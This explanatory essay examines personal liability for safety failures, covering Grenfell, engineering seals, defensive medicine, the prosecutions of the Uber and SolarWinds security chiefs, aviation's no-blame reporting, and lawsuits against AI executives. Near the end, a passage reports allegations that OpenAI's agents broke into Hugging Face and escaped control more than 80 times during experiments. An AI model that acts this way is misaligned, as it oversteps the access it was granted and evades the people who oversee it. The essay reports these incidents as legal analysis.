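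The public inquiry into the refurbishment, quoted by Keating Chambers, a group of barristers, found that three firms "were not familiar with or did not understand" the relevant regulations and guidance. Studio E, the architects, specified the dangerous materials, and Rydon, the main contractor, and Harley, its cladding subcontractor, used them. The council's building inspectors, who should have caught the mistake, did not properly examine the design or the materials. Counsel to the inquiry, Richard Millett, described the firms' attempts to blame one another as a "merry-go-round of buck-passing".

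The Grenfell inquiry's chairman, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation, according to Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people*. He also condemned the deliberate manipulation of fire tests and misrepresentation of the results.

A heavier penalty might deter a manager from hiding a bad test result, but it does much less to influence an architect who does not realize that the panels will burn. Gross negligence manslaughter already carried a maximum sentence of life imprisonment in 2017, so the people who worked on Grenfell had, in theory, more to lose than any banker in New England.

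### What the Building Safety Act changed

Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022, which made it harder for companies to outlast or abandon their liabilities. Before then, people with unsafe homes usually had six years to sue under the Defective Premises Act 1972. The new Act allows 30 years for claims that arose before June 2022 and 15 years for later ones. In May 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed that the longer periods apply retrospectively and to some related claims. Greenwood (2025) explains that this makes it easier for developers who have paid for repairs to recover the money from whoever did the defective work. Allowing claims over flats built in the 1990s cannot change how well they were built, but it may show today's builders that the passage of time will not necessarily protect them from being sued.

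Property developers often create a separate company for each project. Once it has sold the flats, the company may have no money left, which makes it judgment-proof by design. The High Court can now make a building liability order, which extends that company's liability to an associated company. Two companies are associated if, at any point after the work began, one controlled the other or a third company controlled both. The order can cover the liabilities of a company that no longer exists. It applies to claims under the 1972 Act and to dangers from fire or structural failure, if the court considers it just and equitable.

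Hogan Lovells' *UK Building Safety Act* reports that in the first such order, the court made a wealthier parent company liable for its project company's building defects. These orders apply only to companies, so they do not make directors pay with their own money.

The Act also requires every occupied high-rise residential building to have an "accountable person" who manages the risk of fire and collapse. This covers buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high with at least two homes. According to Health and Safety Executive guidance, the accountable person can be an organisation, and is usually whoever owns the shared parts of the building or must repair them. During construction, separate rules require the client to appoint a principal designer and a principal contractor, which can also be companies.

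The criminal provisions affect individuals more directly. An accountable person who breaks the safety rules without a reasonable excuse, and so puts someone at significant risk of death or serious injury, can go to prison for up to two years. If a company commits the offence, a director or manager is also guilty if he consented to it, connived in it or caused it by neglect. The reason given in the Act's official notes, according to the law firm Gowling WLG, is that companies act only through individuals. Because neglect counts, a director may be guilty because he avoided reading the fire reports.

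Parliament made one exception for volunteers. Residents who run their own building through a company can appoint a paid director to look after safety, and the unpaid directors are then not personally liable in this way. Without the exception, many residents would presumably refuse to serve, just as candidates for company boards have done.

### The Grenfell cases in late 2026

These changes came too late to affect criminal liability for the fire itself. On 30 September 2026 London's police announced that they had sent prosecutors their full case files. Reuters' *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026) reports that the possible charges include corporate and gross negligence manslaughter, fraud and misconduct in public office. The files cover 54 people and 20 companies and organisations. The organisations include the housing ministry and the local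 council, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026).

The police have examined the roles of more than 15,000 people and 700 organisations, and are having replicas of parts of Grenfell Tower built for a possible trial. Prosecutors have promised to decide on charges before the tenth anniversary of the fire, in June 2027. Lawyers expect any prosecutions to be difficult, which Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* attributes to the number of potential defendants and the complex chains of responsibility between them.

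The victims' civil claims have ended in settlements, but little of the money seems to have come from the people who made the decisions. Common Wealth, a think tank that campaigns for tougher corporate accountability, examines Arconic, which made the cladding panels, in *Unpunished and Undeterred* (August 2026). By its account, Arconic's settlements gave $43 million to survivors and bereaved families and $74 million to shareholders who complained of misleading statements about the panels' safety. Insurers covered all but $2 million of the total. Several key individuals kept positions of responsibility at the company.

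The council and the organisation that managed the tower are also suing companies for £360 million for their own losses, and the refurbishment contractor denied liability in June 2026 (Janes, 2026, *Grenfell Contractor Denies Liability In Council's £360M Claim*). Some defendants argue that the council and its managers made the losses worse by mismanaging the building and the aftermath of the fire. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Court orders quantum disclosure ahead of mediation of claim*, the judges thought a trial could realistically start in October 2028 at the earliest and could last until July 2029, but they hope the parties will settle first.

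For a manager cutting corners in 2016, the end of these cases was more than a decade away, a much longer delay than New England's bankers faced.

### Has liability made buildings safer?

There seems to be very little measured evidence that liability has made buildings safer, and nothing as good as the New England study of bankers. Deadly collapses are rare in rich countries, so researchers would have to follow many buildings for a long time. Legislators also tend to change several things at once. The Spinetta law extended liability, insurance and inspection across all of France. Even if French buildings have had fewer serious defects since 1978, it would be hard to tell which of the three was responsible.

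England has also introduced new liabilities alongside regulatory approvals, which makes their effects hard to separate. A regulator must now approve the design of a high-rise residential building before construction starts and check the finished building before anyone moves in. If fires become less deadly, these approvals may have done more than the threat of prison.

Building codes have better evidence behind them. *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) estimates that the stricter statewide code Florida introduced in the early 2000s reduced insured wind losses by as much as 72 percent. The code told builders what to build and inspectors could check whether they had built it, so it did not depend on builders fearing the loss of their own homes.

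Liability is still useful, because inspectors miss things and someone has to answer for work that breaks the code. But liability and codes are hard to separate, even in principle, because courts and licensing boards often use the code to decide who was careless. Gillum's case would have been far less clear without an agreed standard for how much weight a walkway should hold.

### Could an engineer seal an AI model?

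An engineer who seals a bridge design can compare the load on each part with the strength that a published standard requires. AI developers can test whether a model gives dangerous answers or deceives its users, but they cannot yet calculate from its design how it will behave in every situation that matters. If an engineer sealed a model and it later caused a disaster, a licensing board would have no settled requirement to judge him against and would have to decide with hindsight what he should have done.

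A seal also requires someone who can check the whole design. On a large building, one engineer can follow the load from the roof to the foundations, relying on specialists for some of the parts. Nobody can inspect a frontier model in that way. Its developers choose the data and the training method, but the training process sets billions of numerical values that no one chose individually or can read like a drawing. And while a bridge mostly stays as the engineer left it, a model's uses change after release as customers connect it to new tools and give it new tasks.

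Even for ordinary software, which is easier to inspect than an AI model, licensing engineers failed to catch on in the United States. Texas began to license software engineers in 1998. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading society of computer scientists, opposed licensing as premature. The NSPE, a society of professional engineers, argued that the public needed protection where software ran emergency dispatch systems and power grids. Supporters eventually persuaded NCEES, the council that sets the country's engineering examinations, to offer one in software engineering from 2013.

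Only 81 candidates took the examination in its first five sittings, and NCEES dropped it after April 2019. IEEE-USA, an engineers' organisation that had helped to develop it, blamed part of the shortage on the general engineering examination that candidates had to pass first, which covered subjects many competent software engineers had not studied. Most software engineers also had no need for a licence, because many states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, and companies could sell almost any software without an engineer's seal. The low turnout is therefore better evidence of the lack of a legal requirement than of whether licensing would have improved the software.

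For AI, a seal would be more practical if it certified a narrower claim. A licensed engineer could certify that staff ran a specified set of tests on the released version of the model and reported every result. One competent person could check that, and a board could later verify it. The seal would stake a named person's career on the test results, which nobody's seal did for the panels at Grenfell, though it would not prove that the model was safe. The law would also have to forbid release without the seal. Otherwise the company could overrule the engineer and still blame him afterwards.

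## Doctors and security chiefs who can be sued or prosecuted

Doctors and security chiefs have less control over outcomes than an engineer who can check the numbers on a drawing before sealing it. A patient may die of her disease even if her doctor treats her correctly, and a company's security chief has to defend systems that other people built, on a budget that other people set. Victims or regulators can sue either one when things go badly, and prosecutors occasionally bring charges. Most staff at an AI company would be in a similar position, since each would control only part of what a model does.

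### How far doctors go to protect themselves

In medicine, defensive practice is called defensive medicine. A doctor may order a scan he thinks the patient does not need, because a jury might later ask why he left it out. He may also turn away patients who are likely to do badly.

*Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (Studdert et al., 2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that attract many lawsuits, and 93 percent said they practised defensively. Of those who described their most recent defensive act, 43 percent had ordered an unnecessary scan. More worryingly, 42 percent of all the doctors said they had cut back their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients with complicated illnesses.

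But Pennsylvania was then in a crisis over the price of malpractice insurance, and doctors who wanted limits on lawsuits had a reason to stress the problem. The survey also can't show how much care would change if the threat disappeared. That is hard to test because, as NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) points out, there are few places where some patients can sue and similar patients cannot.

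*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used a rule in the American military that barred active-duty service members from suing over negligent care at a military hospital. Their spouses and children could sue over care at the same hospital, and everyone could sue over care at a civilian one.

Soldiers and their families differ in age and health, so Frakes and Gruber compared how each group's care changed when a hospital on a military base closed. Soldiers who would have gone there went to civilian hospitals, where they gained the right to sue. Their families also had to switch hospitals, but they had already been able to sue, so the change in their care shows the effect of switching alone. Any further change in the soldiers' care probably came from the new threat of a lawsuit.

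They used this method to estimate that doctors' immunity from lawsuits cut spending on hospital stays by 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. In the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they attribute much of the reduction to fewer diagnostic tests.

Frakes and Gruber call this evidence suggestive, and 5 percent could be too low. When a family sues over care at a military hospital, the defendant is the government, not the doctor. The families' doctors may therefore also have become more defensive after the move, which would hide part of the effect. Because most soldiers are young and fit, a small increase in serious harm would also be hard to detect. Still, 5 percent is much less than one might expect from a survey in which nearly every doctor admitted to practicing defensive medicine.

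### Why the type of liability matters in childbirth

If doctors perform many caesarean sections only to avoid being sued, limiting lawsuits should reduce the number of caesareans. *First Do No Harm* (Currie and MacLeod, 2008) tested this with American birth records from 1989 to 2001, when states were changing their malpractice laws in different ways.

Some states capped the damages that patients could win for pain and suffering, which reduces the pressure on careless doctors. Others abolished the "deep pockets" rule, which can increase that pressure. The rule lets a patient collect all her damages from any defendant who was partly to blame. If a jury awards $1 million and finds an obstetrician 80 percent at fault and the hospital 20 percent, the patient can collect the whole sum from the hospital, which is usually richer. Without the rule, she can collect only $200,000 from the hospital and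 must pursue the obstetrician for the rest.

Currie and MacLeod found that abolishing the deep pockets rule reduced both caesareans and complications of labour, while caps on damages increased both. A simple theory of defensive medicine predicts the opposite. A likely explanation is that some doctors performed unnecessary caesareans because they were better paid or more convenient, but performed fewer when they feared a lawsuit.

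The result for complications is weaker than the result for caesareans. Healthcare Economist's *Tort Reform and Birth Outcomes* (2008) quotes the published paper as finding that caps increased complications only "in some specifications". But the reforms had less effect on high-risk births, which fits the explanation, because doctors have less choice about how to proceed in those cases.

Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012), in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry*, found no link between bad birth outcomes and either insurance premiums or malpractice reforms. They suspect that liability leads obstetricians to take precautions that aren't worth their cost. Zabinski and Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, studied hospital care more generally and found evidence that some non-fatal harms became more common after states capped damages.

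The effect of liability seems to depend on what else is influencing the doctor, so these studies do not support a general claim that suing doctors makes patients safer or that it only wastes money. Liability encourages too many tests because an extra test protects the doctor and often earns someone a fee. It can discourage unnecessary operations, which may also earn a fee but expose the doctor to a lawsuit if they go wrong.

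Most American doctors also have malpractice insurance, which pays nearly all the damages. Its price depends more on their specialty and location than on their own record. Like company directors, they mainly risk losing time, peace of mind and reputation.

### The breach that Uber's security chief concealed

Insurance cannot spare a security chief from serving a criminal sentence. The best-known case of a security chief who received one is Joe Sullivan's. Uber hired him in 2015, soon after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection regulator, began investigating a data breach there. A hacker had found a login key in public code online and used it to download data on tens of thousands of drivers.

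In November 2016 Sullivan testified to the FTC under oath about Uber's security. Ten days later he learned that hackers had broken in again, using the same kind of key. The Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation* reports that the breach affected about 57 million users and drivers, and that Sullivan told a subordinate they "can't let this get out".

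*USA v. Sullivan* (2025), the Ninth Circuit's decision on his appeal, describes what he did next. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 to delete the data and sign a secrecy agreement. The company disguised the payment as a reward from its bug bounty programme, which paid outside researchers to find flaws. The agreement, which Sullivan helped to draft, did not mention that the hackers had taken data. He kept the breach from Uber's chief lawyer and approved new statements to the FTC that the company encrypted its stored data, although the breach had shown that some was unencrypted. When a new chief executive arrived in 2017, Sullivan told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

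In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision (concealing someone else's felony). Neither charge concerned how the hackers got in. According to SecurityWeek's *Former Uber CSO Joe Sullivan Avoids Prison Time Over Data Breach Cover-Up*, prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison. The judge gave him three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine.

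On appeal, Sullivan argued that any duty to tell the FTC belonged to Uber and not to him personally. The judges did not need to settle that point, because they were sure the jury had also found that he deliberately caused Uber to break its own duty, which was enough to convict him. An employee who controls only part of what a company discloses can therefore still be guilty of making it hide something.

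He also argued that the secrecy agreement had made the hackers' access legitimate after the fact. The Ninth Circuit replied that the hackers needed permission when they got in. Under any other rule, it said, hackers could steal data, demand a ransom and insist on retroactive permission as part of the deal.

The court upheld his conviction in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 29 June shows that the justices declined to hear the case. Sullivan had told Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time of the breach, that the hackers had signed, but prosecutors never charged Kalanick.

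### The case against SolarWinds and Timothy Brown

In late 2020 the software company SolarWinds learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its network-monitoring program, which many companies and government agencies used. The American government attributed the attack to Russian intelligence. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown.

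The SEC accused them of misleading investors by describing the company's security as better than they knew it to be. Its evidence included internal presentations in which Brown had warned that important systems were vulnerable. The SEC also argued that poor cybersecurity amounted to a failure of the company's internal accounting controls, the claim that came closest to making weak security itself an offence.

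In July 2024 the judge rejected most of the claims, including the accounting claim. Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) reports that the judge let a narrow set of fraud claims against Brown continue. These concerned a statement about security practices that SolarWinds had published on its website before the attack.

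The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed in principle to settle. But on 20 November the SEC permanently dropped the case. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the court filing did not explain what had changed. The SEC's notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), says the decision does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on any other case, so security chiefs cannot assume that the SEC won't sue them.

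No court decided whether Brown had misled anyone, and he paid no penalty, but he spent two years as a defendant. One of his lawyers at Latham & Watkins says Brown had a heart attack on the day he learned of the charges. More than fifty security professionals and organisations had asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Cooley's *Motion of Chief Information Security Officers and Cybersecurity Organizations* (2024).

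The two cases show why it matters whether the law punishes someone for having a problem or for hiding it. Sullivan's crime was concealing the breach, and he would have committed no crime if he had reported it promptly. Brown wrote down his concerns and shared them with colleagues, as a good security chief should, and the SEC used them as evidence that he knew the public statement was false. If it was false, investors deserved protection from it. But another security chief might conclude that it is safer to put fewer warnings in writing.

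### How other security chiefs responded

Evidence on how security chiefs have reacted comes mostly from surveys by companies that sell security products and benefit from anxious customers. In Splunk's *The CISO Report* (2026), 78 percent of 650 security chiefs worried about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56 percent a year earlier. According to Oxford Economics' *The CISO Report 2026* (2026), the interviews took place in July and August 2025. That was before the SEC dropped its case, so the figure may since have fallen. Of those surveyed, 96 percent were also responsible for managing AI risks at their companies.

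BlackFog's *Personal Liability Concerns Impact 70% of Cybersecurity Leaders* (2024) found that 70% of respondents thought less of the security chief's job because of stories about personal liability. About a third saw the prosecutions as a no-win situation, in which security chiefs suffer at work if they report failures and risk prosecution if they don't. The respondents were 400 IT decision-makers in Britain and the United States, according to BetaNews' *70 percent of cybersecurity leaders worry about personal liability*, so not all of them were security chiefs.

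The same survey showed some sign of greater care. TechRadar's *Security leaders don't want to be held personally liable for attacks* reports that 44 percent said their companies had introduced new processes to reduce their exposure, and 41 percent said their boards were taking security more seriously. But only 10 percent had seen more money for security. In another survey, by the internet company Fastly (2025), 93 percent of organisations had changed their policies over the previous year because of concern about security chiefs' liability, and 41 percent had given security chiefs a larger part in the board's strategic decisions.

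Many of the other changes protect the security chief more clearly than the customer. Gartner's *How are U.S. CISOs Addressing Liability Risk* asked American security chiefs what they were doing besides buying insurance. A quarter were changing their employment contracts, 18 percent were consulting a personal lawyer, and 27 percent were having another department, such as legal or compliance, decide when a breach had officially occurred. This can be reasonable, because the definition of a breach is partly legal, but it also takes the decision away from the people who understand the intrusion best.

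None of these surveys measured whether companies had fewer breaches or reported them sooner. The nearest evidence on reporting comes from Splunk's *CISOs Gain Influence in the C-Suite and Boardrooms Worldwide* (2025), based on a mid-2024 survey. In it, 21 percent of security chiefs said someone had pressed them not to report a compliance issue, and 59 percent said they would become whistleblowers if their organisation ignored its legal obligations. Stated intentions are weak evidence of behaviour, and the pressure not to report may have existed long before Sullivan's prosecution.

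### Why fear of blame keeps problems hidden

Suppose a security chief finds a serious fault that nobody else has noticed. If he reports it, he will lose $100,000 in pay and prospects for having allowed it. If he keeps quiet, there is a 10 percent chance that someone will discover it, and he will then lose the same $100,000 plus a penalty for concealment. Silence costs him, on average, $10,000 plus a tenth of the penalty, so he will report the fault only if the penalty is more than $900,000.

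If *E* is the penalty for a fault, *C* the extra penalty for hiding it and *q* the chance that a hidden fault is discovered, reporting the fault carries a lower expected penalty than hiding it when *C > E(1 − q)/q*. Doubling the penalty for the fault doubles the concealment penalty needed to make a doctor or security chief report it. If the fault carried no penalty, any penalty for hiding it would be enough.

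Double liability did not penalize New England's bankers for admitting a bad loan, but a nurse who gives the wrong drug may get into trouble by reporting it. Amy Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compared drug errors in eight hospital nursing units and was surprised to find that the better-led teams seemed to make more of them. A researcher who did not know the error rates then observed the units. In those with high rates, nurses talked openly about mistakes, while in some of those with low rates they feared punishment. Edmondson concluded that the well-led teams were probably revealing more errors rather than making more. The sample is small, but it shows how a low number of reported problems can mislead a manager.

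### Reporting without punishment in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. After the controller cleared them to approach, the crew misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

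The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports.

A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake can send NASA a form describing it. Analysts may phone for more details. They then remove anything that identifies the people involved and return the part of the form with the sender's name, which the sender can keep as proof of the report. NASA warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards and puts the anonymous reports in a public database.

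The FAA cannot use a report to NASA to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. When the FAA learns of a violation in another way, such as from radar records, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record, but it normally waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the violation to NASA within ten days. It does not waive the penalty for deliberate violations, or for anyone who has committed another violation in the previous five years.

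People have sent NASA more than two million reports. The clearest evidence that protection encourages reporting comes from Denmark, where air traffic controllers had feared punishment and publicity if they admitted mistakes. In 2001 parliament made reporting compulsory, protected those who reported within 72 hours, and made it an offence to break their confidentiality. The protection did not cover accidents, sabotage, or negligence due to drink or drugs. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network, records that reports to the Danish air traffic service rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

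Mandatory reporting may explain part of that increase, and more reports do not necessarily mean fewer crashes. Air travel has become much safer since the 1970s, but the same period also brought better training, more reliable engines and cockpit alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. The case for the scheme rests partly on examples like Dulles, where another airline already had the information that could have saved the TWA passengers.

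### Punishing only concealment and recklessness

Some fear that personal liability will make people hide things. To reduce that risk, the law could follow aviation in sparing honest mistakes while still punishing anyone who conceals a danger or recklessly ignores it. Safety specialists call this a just culture. Under such a rule, a programmer who left a login key in Uber's code could report it safely, while Sullivan would still be guilty. Brown's internal warnings would count in his favour, but they would not excuse him if he had knowingly approved a false public statement.

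The case for holding people with partial control personally liable is most persuasive when they concealed something. A security chief cannot guarantee that nobody will break in, but he can avoid lying about a break-in. A court can also judge concealment more easily than competence, because messages and false statements leave a record and the court does not have to decide how much security would have been enough.

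One drawback of the rule is that people who are merely careless escape punishment. This is easier to accept in aviation, where a careless pilot may die in the crash, than for a security chief who is in no such danger. Employers would have to deal with ordinary carelessness through training, demotion or dismissal, and if those consequences are harsh enough, staff will again have a reason to hide mistakes. The line between a mistake and recklessness may also look clearer after a disaster than it did before. And the law would have to treat deliberate ignorance as a form of recklessness, or people could escape punishment by not investigating.

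People also need to trust whoever receives their reports. The FTC was already investigating Uber, and when it learned of the second breach, it withdrew its acceptance of an earlier settlement and drew up a new one with more reporting duties. A confidential channel like NASA's might have led someone to report the exposed keys before the hackers found them. It would not have protected Sullivan by the time he learned of the theft, because even in aviation the immunity does not cover accidents.

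## AI founders and chief executives as defendants

The founder or chief executive of an AI company can often decide what it builds and when to release it to the public, which makes them a more natural target for a lawsuit than a security chief, who works for somebody else. A bereaved mother and the states of Kentucky and Florida have each sued such people personally over harm they blame on chatbots. As of early December 2026, none of the three suits had led to a reported judgment requiring an individual to pay.

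### The founders of Character.AI

Character.AI is an app on which people chat with AI characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and became deeply attached to a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, along with Google and the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a summary by some of the family's lawyers, describes the case as the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company.

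Garcia's reasons for suing the founders go back to their time at Google, where, by her account, they worked on a conversational model called LaMDA. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. In August 2024 their company announced a $2.7 billion deal to license its model to Google, which rehired them both. Garcia alleged that the founders had personally coded much of the model, had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules, and had then left little more than a shell behind. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to accept her account as true for the purposes of its May 2025 order, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

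The founders replied that a Florida court had no authority over them. Garcia's lawyers conceded that the founders' own dealings with Florida were not enough to give the court authority. They argued instead that the two men were the company's "alter egos", so its dealings with the state counted as theirs. This is a form of piercing the corporate veil, in which a court ignores the legal separation between a company and its owners. Florida's test requires that the owners dominated the company so completely that it had no real existence of its own, that they used the corporate form fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the injury.

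Judge Anne Conway kept the founders in the case for the time being because some of the allegations could conceivably support the alter-ego theory, but she did not decide whether it applied to them. They could ask again to be dismissed after Garcia had had 90 days to gather evidence. The founders had also objected that nobody accused them of taking part in any negligence. Conway did not examine that objection, because the company's acts would count as theirs if the alter-ego theory succeeded. She let most of the claims against the company and Google go ahead.

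In August 2025 the founders tried again, arguing that the company had observed corporate formalities, hired more than 100 people and raised money from several independent investors (Miller, 2025, *Character.AI cofounders fight 'alter-ego' theory in US lawsuit over teen's suicide*). In December Garcia responded that one of the founders had essentially controlled the company (Capriel, 2025, *Character.AI Exec Can't Exit Teen's Suicide Suit, Mom Argues*). In January 2026 the two sides told the court they had agreed to settle, apparently before the judge had ruled on the question. The terms are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the founders paid anything themselves.

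The founders' argument looks fairly strong. The company raised $193 million in 2023, and investors rarely put that much into a company that exists only on paper. People in technology also often leave an employer that won't release a product and start a company that will, and doing so is not obviously a misuse of the corporate form.

Even if Garcia had won on this point, the alter-ego test would be a poor way to encourage care, because it concerns how the owners treated the company, not its users. A founder can protect himself by keeping proper minutes and separate bank accounts, which does not make a chatbot safer for a child.

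### Kentucky's suit against the same founders

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies and both founders on 8 January 2026, the same week as the settlement. *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies* (2026) also calls the defendants one another's alter egos, but it puts more weight on the founders' own conduct. It alleges that each coded and designed a substantial part of the model and directed the company's staff.

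The simplest legal way to hold an individual liable is to show that they took part in the wrong. Limited liability protects owners from their company's debts, but it does not protect anyone from liability for their own wrongs. A lorry driver who carelessly runs someone over is liable along with his employer, and the same principle applies to a founder who carelessly designs a product.

Kentucky also has to show what the founders knew. Part of its evidence is a February 2022 research paper on LaMDA that both men co-wrote. The state says they released Character.AI that September without finishing the safety work the paper had left for the future. It quotes a 2023 interview in which Shazeer said that large companies worry about products that can say anything, and that he had wanted to "launch as fast as we can".

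The founders have an obvious defense to at least part of the complaint. Kentucky objects to Stories, a feature from late 2025 that lets under-18s set up scenes between characters, but Google had rehired both founders more than a year earlier. A product's original designer is not responsible for everything his successors add. A claim based on participation therefore has to connect each defendant with particular decisions, which is harder than showing that he founded the company.

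### Florida's suit against Sam Altman

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. He said they had "ignored internal and external safety warnings", according to *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (Associated Press, 2026). The state argues that they broke its consumer protection law by promoting ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous, especially to children. It also wants the court to treat ChatGPT as a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with rights the whole community shares.

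The Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global* (2026) alleges that Altman directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies, personally chose which features to release, and profited from those choices. This theory of participation does not require him to own any of OpenAI, whereas veil piercing normally reaches only owners. But being chief executive is not enough to make him liable, and Florida will probably have to show that he took part in the alleged deception, or knew of it and had the power to stop it.

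One advantage of suing over deception is that a public statement is easy to trace to the person who made it. In its complaint, the state notes that Altman promoted GPT-5, a model released in 2025, as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". But that boast was about ability, and the state still has to connect Altman to the reassurances it says OpenAI gave to parents.

OpenAI's reported defence has so far been about which court should hear the case. *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (Breckenridge, 2026) reports that the case was before Cannon in July and that the state was trying to return it to state court. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* describes OpenAI as fighting to keep the case away from a state jury. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026)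 reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. The ruling did not address whether Altman is liable. He will presumably argue that approving products is an ordinary part of a chief executive's job and does not make every resulting harm his own wrong.

On 28 September Florida asked for an injunction. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the injunction would stop OpenAI and Altman from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without guardrails from a third party. Rohrer (2026), *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, reports that Uthmeier had earlier widened his investigation of the company to include possible criminal charges. No ruling on the injunction had been reported by early December.

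An injunction could worry Altman more than damages would, because a court can fine or jail someone who knowingly disobeys its order. Florida may not have needed to sue him for this, because an injunction against a company normally also binds any of its officers who know about it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that July. *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* names no individual. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", placeholders that let the state add people or companies later if it learns they were responsible.

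The complaint blames an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections from its models during experiments, then ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. That allegation is enough for a case against a company, but whether the signs were ignored or missed would matter a great deal to an individual defendant, because someone who missed them may just have been busy and not have chosen to disregard them.

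The state wants a court order to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and civil penalties. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and that OpenAI had acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. Florida's complaint puts OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion, so a penalty that small would not influence anyone's decisions. But a court could count many more violations, for example one for each customer OpenAI misled.

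### Convicting an executive who did not know

A third legal route does not require proof of who ignored what. John Park was the president of Acme Markets, an American grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Government inspectors found rats in the company's Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him about it. His staff told him that a local manager was dealing with the problem, but when the inspectors returned a few months later they found fresh signs of rodents. Prosecutors charged Park personally under federal food law, and the jury convicted him, which led to a fine of $250.

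Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a senior officer can be guilty of a violation that he neither committed nor knew about. Slabe (2026) explains in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that the officer has a defence if he can show he was powerless to prevent it. The Supreme Court upheld a conviction under the doctrine in *United States v. Park* in 1975, following a similar decision in 1943. Courts have sometimes imposed more than a token fine. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg producers whose company had sold eggs contaminated with salmonella.

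The Park doctrine removes the incentive to stay ignorant, because an executive who asks no questions remains liable. But it applies only where a statute creates a suitable offence, mainly in food, drug and environmental law, and Congress has passed no such statute for AI. Tsetis used to sell hair supplements, which food and drug law covers, so his call for AI executives to face similar liability is in effect a call to extend something like the Park doctrine to AI, although with a narrower test of fault.

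Rats in a warehouse are also easier to judge than a dangerous AI model. Everyone agreed that the rats should not be there, an inspector could see the droppings, and Park knew what he had to fix. Holding AI executives liable in the same way would require a statute that defined just as clearly what they had to prevent.

### Whom the new proposals would reach

In autumn 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley told a Senate hearing that when a recklessly made product does serious damage, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible".

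Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that the plan Hawley had outlined the day before would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. An executive could be at risk if he met the definition of a developer or had personally joined in the crime, but his title alone would not make him liable.

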